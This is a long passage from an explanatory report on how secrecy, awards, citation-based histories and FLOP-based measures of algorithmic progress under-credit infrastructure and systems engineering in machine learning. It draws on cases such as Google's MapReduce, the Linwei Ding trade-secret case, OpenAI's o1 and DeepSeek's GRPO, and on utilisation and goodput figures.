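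Companies also have reasons to publish their engineering. Few rivals have the thousands of GPUs they would need to benefit from a better way of coordinating that many. A good systems paper may also attract engineers or, for a company that rents out computers, customers. The surveys recorded the opinions of managers at manufacturers decades ago, so they can suggest a motive but can't show how AI companies act on it.

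Google has both published its research and held it back. In 2004 Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat published a paper on MapReduce, the company's system for spreading a computation over a large cluster and coping when machines crash. A writer in the London Review of Books (2025) finds it "astonishing" that Google published its solution to a problem so central to its business. Programmers elsewhere used the paper to build Hadoop, a free version that many companies adopted. MapReduce was infrastructure work, but it had a name and a paper, and it has a large place in later accounts of computing. In 2023 Dean told Google's researchers to hold back on publishing.

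### The case of Linwei Ding

A criminal case gave outsiders an idea of what Google kept secret. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents covered the design of Google's own AI chips and of its GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

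In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret convictions, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

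In this case, Google's engineers had written up their work at length, and the company had kept the documents private. The public record of that work is thin because of secrecy, not because nobody found time to write. Outsiders usually cannot check the reason for such a gap.

The Ding case is weaker evidence that Google guards infrastructure more closely than ideas. Ding's job was to write software for Google's data centres, so those were the secrets he could reach. An employee who worked on Gemini's architecture might have taken something different. Google had also published papers on several generations of the same chip family, including one in April 2023, shortly after Dean's instruction. It was evidently willing to describe the general design of its machines, and at least to help prosecutors take an employee to court over the details.

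### Secrecy about ideas

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the best-documented case of a company hiding an idea. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more compute both in training and in answering. The two graphs showing this had no numbers on their compute axes. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

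Researchers elsewhere spent months trying to work out the method. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, sorted the public guesses into four groups in a talk that autumn. Some people thought OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. Others suspected a search through many possible lines of reasoning, like the search game-playing programs use to choose a move.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that reached similar results and was simpler than many of the guesses. Its paper on the R1 model describes giving a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer gets a reward *r*, which depends mainly on whether it is correct, and its advantage is

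*A* = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely, with the same clipping as in PPO. The group average replaces the second network that PPO normally needs to estimate how well an attempt should go. DeepSeek had introduced this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in a 2024 paper. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also reported little success with grading individual steps and searching through lines of reasoning.

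Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had therefore kept a major idea out of the published record for only about four months. DeepSeek published it and got the citations, and GRPO became the name people know. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) raises a similar possibility about DeepMind. Its enormous citation counts had overshadowed other researchers, who may get more of the attention if DeepMind publishes less.

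Details of the infrastructure behind reasoning models took longer to appear. In its January paper, DeepSeek said very little about the software that generated and graded answers on a large scale. The company described it in the supplementary material when *Nature* published the paper that September, by which time GRPO was already famous.

One researcher who spoke to the Financial Times went beyond complaining about delays, according to a quote on Slashdot: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." This is one anonymous employee's opinion about a hypothetical, but it fits the other researchers' account that DeepMind was most protective of innovations rivals could use. The Transformer was clearly such an innovation. If Google had kept it private in 2017, the field's most famous named idea might now have a different name and different authors, or other groups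 might have taken years to find it.

OpenAI may have hidden its use of an older idea, mixture of experts, in GPT-4. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model used this design, which OpenAI had not disclosed in its own report or elsewhere. SemiAnalysis also published figures for the number of GPUs and their utilisation, so the leak, if accurate, revealed some of the engineering details too.

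OpenAI withheld both its ideas and its engineering for GPT-4, while Google revealed more about fault recovery than about architecture for the first Gemini models. These cases show that companies don't always publish their ideas and keep their engineering secret. They don't establish the ratio of hidden ideas to hidden engineering, since nobody outside the companies has a list of what they have withheld.

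Ideas are probably harder to keep secret, though. Staff at the leading laboratories have told Albergotti that people change jobs so quickly that the research might as well be published. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, and 14% went to OpenAI, including Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors. A researcher who changes jobs can explain the central idea of o1 to new colleagues in one sentence: reward the model when a program confirms that its answer is right. Explaining what was in Ding's 2,000 pages would take far longer, and much of it would be useless without Google's chips.

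## How a selective record distorts histories of progress

The fourth premise of the complaint is that histories of machine learning rely on the public record of what laboratories did, so they miss whatever that record omits. Interviews can fill some gaps, as Hsu's did for AlexNet, but they are slow, and museum curators have contacted few of the people who kept clusters running in 2020.

### What histories are made from

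Many accounts of machine learning's history start from survey papers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, wrote one of the best known, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), which has 888 references. He explains in the preface that one of his goals was to assign credit. He started from recent results and traced citations back through the decades, and he also consulted experts because authors don't always cite the work they build on. This is a good way to find a neglected idea from 1970 that was published and could have been cited, but it won't lead to an engineer whose work was never described in a paper.

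Statistical studies can be selective in the same way. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which compares companies' research, took its list of innovations from a survey of language models. It traced each innovation to the earliest publication it could find through the survey or the papers on the models it studied. It then used the papers on those models, the ten largest that were publicly documented, to check which had adopted each innovation. An improvement was therefore included only if it appeared in the survey and had its own paper, and it counted as adopted only if a developer had mentioned using it. This method is reasonable for comparing companies' published research, but it misses much of their other work.

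Awards are another common source. Machine learning conferences give test-of-time awards to papers that still matter about ten years later. From the start of 2024 to the summer of 2026, NeurIPS and ICML gave them to six papers. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) named the papers that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks learn by competing, and sequence-to-sequence learning, an approach to tasks such as translation. NeurIPS (2025) chose the Faster R-CNN paper, which presented a method for finding objects in pictures and had more than 56,700 citations. ICML chose papers on DeCAF (reusable image features) in 2024, batch normalisation (a way to keep signals in a network at a steady scale) in 2025, and asynchronous reinforcement learning in 2026 (ICML, 2026).

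None of the six papers is mainly about infrastructure. The last comes closest, because its method ran many copies of an agent in parallel on one ordinary processor and beat the best Atari-playing programs in half the training time, without a GPU. The sequence-to-sequence paper also contains infrastructure work, though few people remember the paper for it. One GPU handled about 1,700 words a second, which was too slow, so the researchers split the network over eight GPUs and reached 6,300.

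Zero out of six is weak evidence of prejudice, because conferences choose from their own old papers. For its 2025 award, ICLR (2025), another large machine learning conference, had its chairs review the papers it published in 2015, and they picked Adam. The paper on TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, appeared at OSDI in 2016, so NeurIPS and ICML could not have chosen it. The ten-year delay also matters. Few researchers in 2016 were training anything on thousands of GPUs, and the PyTorch paper won't be ten years old until 2029. NeurIPS also gave its 2020 award to Hogwild!, a method that lets several processors update the same weights without waiting for one another. Hogwild! is parallel training software, although it also had a memorable name and a theorem.

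The biggest prizes recognise an even narrower range of work. The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award to Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs", but the achievements it singled out were nearly all methods, such as backpropagation. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hinton and John Hopfield, chiefly for two network designs from the 1980s, the Boltzmann machine and the Hopfield network. Developers of today's language models hardly use either. The committee was honouring work with roots in physics, so its citation is not an explanation of ChatGPT. The Nobel rules also allow at most three winners per prize, so the 500 or so people named in the Llama 3 report could not share one.

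Schmidhuber has argued that both awards credited the wrong people. He points out, for example, that Shun-ichi Amari published a learning version of the Hopfield network in 1972. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) does cover hardware, in a section headed "It's the hardware, stupid!", but most of his disputes with the field are about who published an idea first. If they were all settled in his favor, the history would credit different people but would still be mostly about methods.

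### A catalogue of what two models used

Someone could instead start from a finished model and list what went into it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. He wanted to know whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better training methods. He chose innovations that developers had used rather than those that were just famous, and found 36, all related to pretraining.

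Infrastructure is much better represented on this list than in the awards. Seven of the 36 entries make each training step more efficient, for example with faster chip code or less precise numbers, and nine spread training over many machines. Together, these 16 entries make up 44% of the list. Two entries that Barnett files under data, a program for splitting text into tokens and a method for removing duplicated lines from web pages, could also count as infrastructure, which would raise its share to half.

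His figures also suggest why large companies produce so much of this work. Thirteen of the 16 innovations leave the mathematics unchanged, so their inventors could often test them without fully training a model. Eight took negligible training compute. But the tests could require many chips at once. The experiments for PTD-P, Nvidia's way of combining three kinds of parallel training, used hardware capable of about 479,000 trillion operations per second. The Transformer's inventors had hardware capable of about 85 trillion, less than a five-thousandth as much.

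Barnett could study these two models because Meta and DeepSeek described them in detail. He acknowledges that the catalogue misses any innovations Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made for their closed models, and that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3.

Every entry in the catalogue cites a reference, and none covers fault recovery, debugging or testing new machines, although Meta's report discusses failures at length. Barnett gave a row to DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, and cited the V3 report for it. DualPipe, the scheduling method from the same report, has no row, though an earlier pipeline method does. Searching for infrastructure work therefore works well only when the work has a name.

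The catalogue also gives every entry equal weight, so the Transformer counts as much as ZeRO-Offload, a way to move some of the data structures used to train a model from the GPU to ordinary memory. Infrastructure makes up 44% of the entries, but its share of the progress could be much higher or lower.

### The arithmetic of a selective record

A small formula shows how far a biased record could mislead. Suppose that named ideas are responsible for a true share *s* of progress, and that all other work is responsible for the rest. Historians find a fraction *p* of the first kind and a fraction *q* of the second. The apparent share of named ideas in the history is then

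*ps* / (*ps* + *q*(1 − *s*))

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Nobody has measured any of them.

| True share *s* | Ideas recorded *p* | Other work recorded *q* | Apparent share of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 43% |

In the top row, readers would think that named ideas mattered almost seven times as much as everything else, when the true ratio was 1.5 to 1. In the middle row, half of all the work is missing from the record, but the history is still balanced. In the bottom row, companies guard their methods more closely than their engineering, so the history makes ideas look less important than they were.

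The formula is easier to grasp as odds. The apparent odds in favour of ideas are the true odds multiplied by *p*/*q*:

*s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/*q*

Only the ratio of the two recording rates matters.

A count alone establishes little about the true share of named ideas, as running the formula backwards shows. Barnett's catalogue has 20 entries outside his two infrastructure categories, or 56%. The calculation assumes for now that all 20 are named ideas, and it weights every entry equally although entries differ in importance. The true share of ideas would be 22% if they were 4.5 times as likely as infrastructure work to be recorded, as in the top row of the table, and 71% if they were half as likely, as in the bottom row.

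The evidence on secrecy doesn't settle which of these is closer, since OpenAI hid the method behind o1 while Google disclosed more about Gemini's fault recovery than about its architecture. The ratio can also change later. A history of reasoning models written in December 2024 would have lacked the main idea, which DeepSeek published a month later. The details of a restart script are less likely to emerge, because rivals have little reason to rediscover them.

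The formula leaves out the size of improvements. Microsoft's engineers gained about 3% from rewriting one routine, and ten improvements of 3% multiply to a gain of 34%. If people write papers only about large gains, a single method worth 34% will enter the history and the ten small improvements won't, even if reviewers and companies treat ideas and engineering alike. Whether this matters depends on how much progress comes from small improvements, and machine learning's public record is a poor source for measuring that because it is likely to omit them.

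### Two industries with better records

Karpathy ended *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* by asking whether other fields had their own "dark matter". One commenter suggested precision machining, chemical synthesis and the smallpox vaccine. The vaccine needed many later changes, including freeze-drying, to make it safer and easier to store and transport. These examples are anecdotal, but economists had already measured the effect in two industries where internal figures were available.

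The chemical company DuPont gave Samuel Hollander free access to its detailed cost records for several plants that made rayon, an artificial fibre. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), he used thirty years of these records and conversations with staff to estimate how much of the fall in the cost per pound came from technical change and how much from running larger plants. He then broke down the technical changes by type. Technical change accounted for most of the gain in efficiency, and minor changes together accounted for about 80% of the reduction in unit costs. Kenneth Knight reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose computers in 1963, attributing their performance gains to many small improvements by designers.

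In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) studied cracking, which splits the heavy molecules in crude oil into smaller ones that can be used as petrol. Companies introduced nine commercial cracking processes from 1913 onwards, and newer ones generally displaced the old. Enos divided the life of a process into an alpha phase, from invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, which covers everything after that. The beta phase includes bigger plants, advances borrowed from other industries, and operators' growing skill.

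For four of the processes, he compared the resources needed to produce enough fuel for a fixed amount of transport. The table gives the percentage changes that follow from his figures.

| Step | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the Burton process, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Replacing it with Tube and Tank, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% | −31% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
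| Replacing it with the Houdry process, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% | +43% |
| From the first Houdry plant to the first Fluid plant, 1938–42 | −83% | +128% | −26% | −38% |
| Improving the Fluid process, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

Enos had no figures for the Houdry process after its launch, so the fifth row combines its improvement with its replacement. The Tube and Tank and Houdry processes both needed more labour and raw material when introduced than the mature processes they replaced. Later improvements reduced Tube and Tank's use of both. Enos concluded that the beta phase mattered as much as the alpha phase, and that resource use seemed to fall more when companies improved a process than when they replaced it.

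The comparison is slightly unfair to new processes, because it compares each one at its introduction with an old one at its best. Improvements also depend on there being an original process to improve. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* makes both points about the Fluid process, which used a bed of powdered catalyst that flowed like a liquid. In 1942 it was no more profitable than its rivals, and it took fifty years of improvements to realise its potential. According to the same account, none of those improvements equalled "the genius of the concept". A historian could therefore use the Fluid process to argue for the importance of either the original idea or the later improvements.

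Neither study shows that infrastructure work drives machine learning. Enos's beta phase combines sources of improvement that the AI debate tries to separate. Building a larger refinery resembles buying more GPUs, advances from other industries resemble faster chips, and only operating skill is much like the work of a cluster team. Hollander did separate larger plants from technical change, but a minor technical change isn't necessarily infrastructure work. Lowering a network's weight decay, for example, is minor but unrelated to clusters. Infrastructure work can also be a major advance, as ZeRO was for people training large models. Rayon and petrol also stayed roughly the same product, so unit cost captures most of their progress. It would not capture the new abilities that language models have kept gaining.

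The studies apply better to machine learning as a lesson about records. Hollander could add up the minor changes because DuPont had recorded costs at each plant and gave him access to those records. No leading AI laboratory is known to have given an outside historian similar access.

Oil refining also shows that a name can credit the people who developed an idea and omit the person who had it. The Holmes-Manley process was based on an idea that Joseph Adams, an independent inventor, had in about 1909. It was named after R. C. Holmes and F. T. Manley, two Texas Company executives who turned the idea into a working plant. By the 1940s, research departments were doing much of the inventing, and Enos could no longer attribute some of the inventions to individuals.

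### Whether hardware picks the winning ideas

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available machines and software help determine which ideas succeed, whereas this report has so far assumed that ideas and engineering each contribute a separate share of progress. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it beats its rivals because it suits the existing tools, not because it is better.

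Hooker's main example is the long delay before neural networks became practical. Researchers had published several versions of backpropagation between the 1960s and the 1980s, and LeCun had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which need many simple calculations at once, while ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence and keep fetching data through a narrow channel to memory. Engineers built special parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but these were expensive and had no mass market. Several were also better suited to a rival approach to AI based on logic. Most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which also suited that approach because they were designed for handling symbols and rules.

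GPUs changed this by accident. Companies had developed them for graphics and video games, but researchers found in the 2000s that they were also good at multiplying matrices. Hooker compares a Google system from 2012, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one that did the same job a year later using a few GPUs.

If she is right, a history organised around ideas leaves people out and, more subtly, mistakes the ideas that won for the best ones available. FlashAttention can be read as an example. Before it appeared, researchers had proposed many approximations to attention because the exact version was slow on long texts. Many did less arithmetic but ran no faster in practice. Once Dao and colleagues had made exact attention fast, there was less reason to use the approximations, so better GPU code helped decide which method won.

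This doesn't quite support the complaint about infrastructure workers, though. The people who designed early GPUs were mostly thinking about games, and success in a lottery reflects luck more than merit. The true share *s* in the formula is also hard to define. If a breakthrough needs both a good idea and a suitable machine, removing either one removes the whole gain, so there is no correct way to say that 60% of it belonged to the idea. The PPO experiments showed a smaller version of this problem, since the value of clipping turned out to depend on the code around it.

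Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One of her examples is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. This put them at a disadvantage, but nobody has shown that they would have succeeded without it. Neural networks also took a long time to succeed for reasons other than hardware. ImageNet did not exist in 1995, and Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network suggests that some useful training methods were missing too.

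The lottery has also become less random since companies began designing chips for neural networks. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers favor methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to Transformers and warns that hardware tuned to them could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, pointing out that researchers can also shape hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates a market for them. Successful ideas therefore partly determine which hardware is built later, and a historian can't treat either as the independent cause of the other.

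### The case for histories of ideas

A history of the whole field might sensibly focus on named ideas, even if they account for less than half of the progress, because an idea can spread to everyone. After the Transformer paper came out, any team could build a Transformer without repeating the work of discovering it. A team that gets 16,384 GPUs to run together has solved the problem for its own cluster, but a laboratory with different chips and a different network must do much of the work again.

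Barnett's catalogue modestly supports this defence. It lists only five of its 36 innovations for both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3: the Transformer, AdamW, ZeRO, byte-pair encoding (which cuts words into common fragments) and rotary position embedding (which encodes each word's position). Only ZeRO comes from his two infrastructure categories, so the two models shared one of 16 infrastructure innovations and four of the other 20. The true gap is probably wider, because DeepSeek-V3 also uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which the catalogue lists only for Llama 3. Two models are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what the defence predicts, since Meta and DeepSeek had different chips and split up their models differently.

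Plenty of engineering spreads as easily as methods do once somebody releases it. PyTorch spared thousands of laboratories from writing their own software, and Microsoft adopted DeepSeek's DeepEP and adjusted its own model to fit it. Such tools belong in the field's history as much as most methods do. Limited spread only justifies leaving out work that stayed inside one company, such as the fix for one cluster's faulty network cards.

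Ideas don't always spread either. Hooker recounts that Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough to build it. When he died in 1871, there was no continuous path from his designs to modern computers, and engineers rediscovered stored memory and conditional instructions about a century after him. Backpropagation also had several inventors before it caught on. Like a restart script, an idea that nobody can run may have to be invented again.

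The defence works best for a history of what researchers now know, and badly for explaining why a particular model appeared when it did or why one company built it first. The Transformer had been public for seven years when Meta trained Llama 3, so it can't explain what set Meta apart from the many groups that knew the same design but had no comparable cluster. Explaining that difference requires an account of the engineering that had to be redone and the money that paid for it.

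## Where infrastructure gains go in measures of algorithmic progress

Some researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a developer needs today to train a model as good as an older one. Fame and citations don't affect this measure, but it usually counts computation in FLOP, so it leaves out infrastructure work that makes the same calculation run faster without changing the number of FLOP.

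### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose an old method needs training compute *C*(old) to reach a certain score and a new method needs only *C*(new). The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is

*C*(old) ÷ *C*(new)

A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has a gain of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who adopts the method and doubles training compute quadruples their effective compute.

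Utilisation, written as a formula, is

FLOP per second spent on the model's own operations ÷ peak FLOP per second

The training compute that ends up in a model is therefore

number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation × goodput

where goodput is the share of the time that goes into steps the final model keeps. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) turns this around and divides a model's FLOP by utilisation and goodput, to find how much hardware time the run really consumed. In its test on 64 GPUs, one way of arranging the work got about 1.2 times as much training out of the same hardware as another.

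A hypothetical cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 20% utilisation, it delivers 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 fault-free days, enough to train a model with 300 billion weights on 9.6 trillion tokens. The engineers then rewrite the slow parts of the software and raise utilisation to 40%. In another 100 days, the same chips can train the same design on 19.2 trillion tokens, which produces a better model.

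An outside analyst has two main ways to estimate the compute used to train each model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, describes both. If the developer has published the number of weights and training tokens, the analyst can count the operations, at about six per weight per token. Otherwise the analyst multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and by an assumed utilisation, typically 30–50% (the table uses 30%).

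| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the cluster delivered | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimate from weights and tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimate from chip time at 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

The engineers get no credit under either method of estimating compute. An analyst who counts operations correctly records that compute doubled, but most readers will assume the company bought more chips. If the analyst instead assumes 30% utilization, the two runs appear to have used the same compute, and the analyst credits the improvement to a better algorithm.

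Epoch AI prefers to count operations because an assumed utilisation rate may be wrong. Forecasters projecting future hardware have to assume one, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses 40% throughout.

The assumption can also make a developer's methods look worse than they are. Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 23.4 billion weights in use for each token and 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips averaged 18% utilisation while they were training, and the run lost 23% of its time to faults, restarts and other uses of the cluster. Someone who knew only the machines and the dates, and assumed 40% utilisation, would estimate 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times too much, and might conclude that Reflection had poor algorithms.

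FlashAttention does extra arithmetic to save time. An estimate of training compute based on the number of weights and tokens is the same with or without it, but a count of every operation the GPU performs would be higher with it, so FlashAttention would look less efficient.

### Published utilisation figures

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) credits Google's PaLM paper, which reported a figure of 46.2%, with popularising this way of measuring utilisation. OpenAI published too little about GPT-3's cluster for readers to calculate its utilisation.

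Recent figures are often lower. Beam, which used the same number of chips as PaLM, reached 21% when running steadily, 13.7% in later training on long texts, and 7.7% on the longest. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on up to 512 GPUs that averaged about 21%, with a peak of 31%, and about 8% in a later stage.

The low percentage doesn't mean that engineers have become worse at their jobs. Beam's GPUs have a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so at 21% each one still did about 470 trillion, more than three times the best rate that Meta reported for OPT. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its GPUs have to keep exchanging data as tokens move between experts. But there may have been room for improvement, since *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion operations per second on the same type of GPU when training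 DeepSeek-V3's design. That benchmark forced every expert to receive an equal share of the tokens, which a real run can't count on.

Developers also calculate utilisation in different ways. To save memory, many discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Beam's figures leave out this repeated work. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, counting it raised the reported figure for a model with 8 billion weights from 26% to 33%.

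The Beam report describes an improvement that no FLOP-based measure would register. The model uses RMSNorm, a named method for keeping signals at a steady size. Its first implementation occupied so much of each GPU that the code for moving data between GPUs had to wait. Reflection's engineers switched to the version in Nvidia's cuDNN library, and each training step took 10% less time. The switch didn't change the method, its mathematics or its compute-equivalent gain.

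Goodput can matter even more. For the last fifth of the Beam run, the team restarted with accumulated fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different schedule for saving the model. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which meant 26% more training per day. These figures still leave out some of the training lost to crashes, because utilisation took a median of 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90% of its usual level.

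Analysts could at least account for utilisation separately if it had risen steadily. Epoch AI tried this when it broke down the growth in leading models' training compute, which had been about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Utilisation seemed to grow 1.1-fold a year and account for 7% of that growth, but only 22 models had usable figures. Epoch left it out and attributed the growth to faster chips, more chips and longer training runs.

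### Two changes with most of the gain

Early measurements of algorithmic progress used image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a total gain of some 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

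Anson Ho has since sharply criticized this estimate. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, he points out that the analysis treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, which is "clearly false". Newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of a later date from the effect of more compute. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower, an argument Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

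A total from a statistical model also doesn't show which improvements produced it. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small Transformer with modern features, swapped one feature at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most features had a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. Together with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the features gave a gain of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total below 100, far less than 22,000.

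Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gain comes mainly from scale-dependent innovations. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains the term in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* with a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who tested the method only on small models would badly underestimate it.

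The Transformer seems to be such a method. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. After subtracting the error that no amount of compute can remove, they found that the Transformer's error fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to *C*^(−0.067). It follows that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows as

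*C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39

where *C* is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower one.

The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per weight. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight, and trained Chinchilla to demonstrate this. The two recipes perform about equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but their performance diverges at larger compute budgets.

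Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other innovations they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms. On that scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. These figures come from the revised version of the paper, in which the researchers halved their original total of 6,930.

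The estimate extrapolates the LSTM trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTMs tested, using experiments that took three days on eight GPUs. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, the total falls to 485, and if it is 25% larger, the total rises to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where there are data. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few did the same for LSTMs, so this comparison may also have a weak baseline.

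The 88% is more robust than the total, since the two changes accounted for most of the gain in all these tests. But it depends on treating mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain also grows with compute, and one of them found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If so, mixture of experts, a third named idea, should have a larger share.

The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe are both published and well known, and dozens of smaller methods add little by comparison. This is good evidence for histories organised around ideas.

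The 88% figure is much weaker evidence about infrastructure, because it is a share of a total that excludes systems work. Gundlach and colleagues write that their measure leaves out advances such as FlashAttention, which save time and energy without reducing FLOP. They also write that methods for splitting a model across GPUs make large-scale training more feasible.

The Transformer's own gain also depends partly on infrastructure work. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all algorithmic progress together might amount to only about a 20-fold gain. The Transformer's advantage could grow into the hundreds only because people built and maintained clusters that could train much larger models. A formula that calculates the gain at 2023's level of compute assigns all of it to the 2017 design.

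The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, if the gain over ordinary Transformers is assumed to be a constant factor of two. Someone who wants to know how fast methods will improve, or whether automated researchers could speed up that improvement, could draw opposite conclusions from the same models.

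### Running to stay in the same place

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses work that FLOP counts leave out, including parallel training software, low-level chip code, less precise number formats and similar "optimizations". He argues that as chips get faster and clusters grow, just maintaining the same utilisation takes a lot of work. An outsider who sees the same utilisation as last year on a much bigger cluster will record growth in compute but no algorithmic progress, although the engineers may have been developing new techniques all year.

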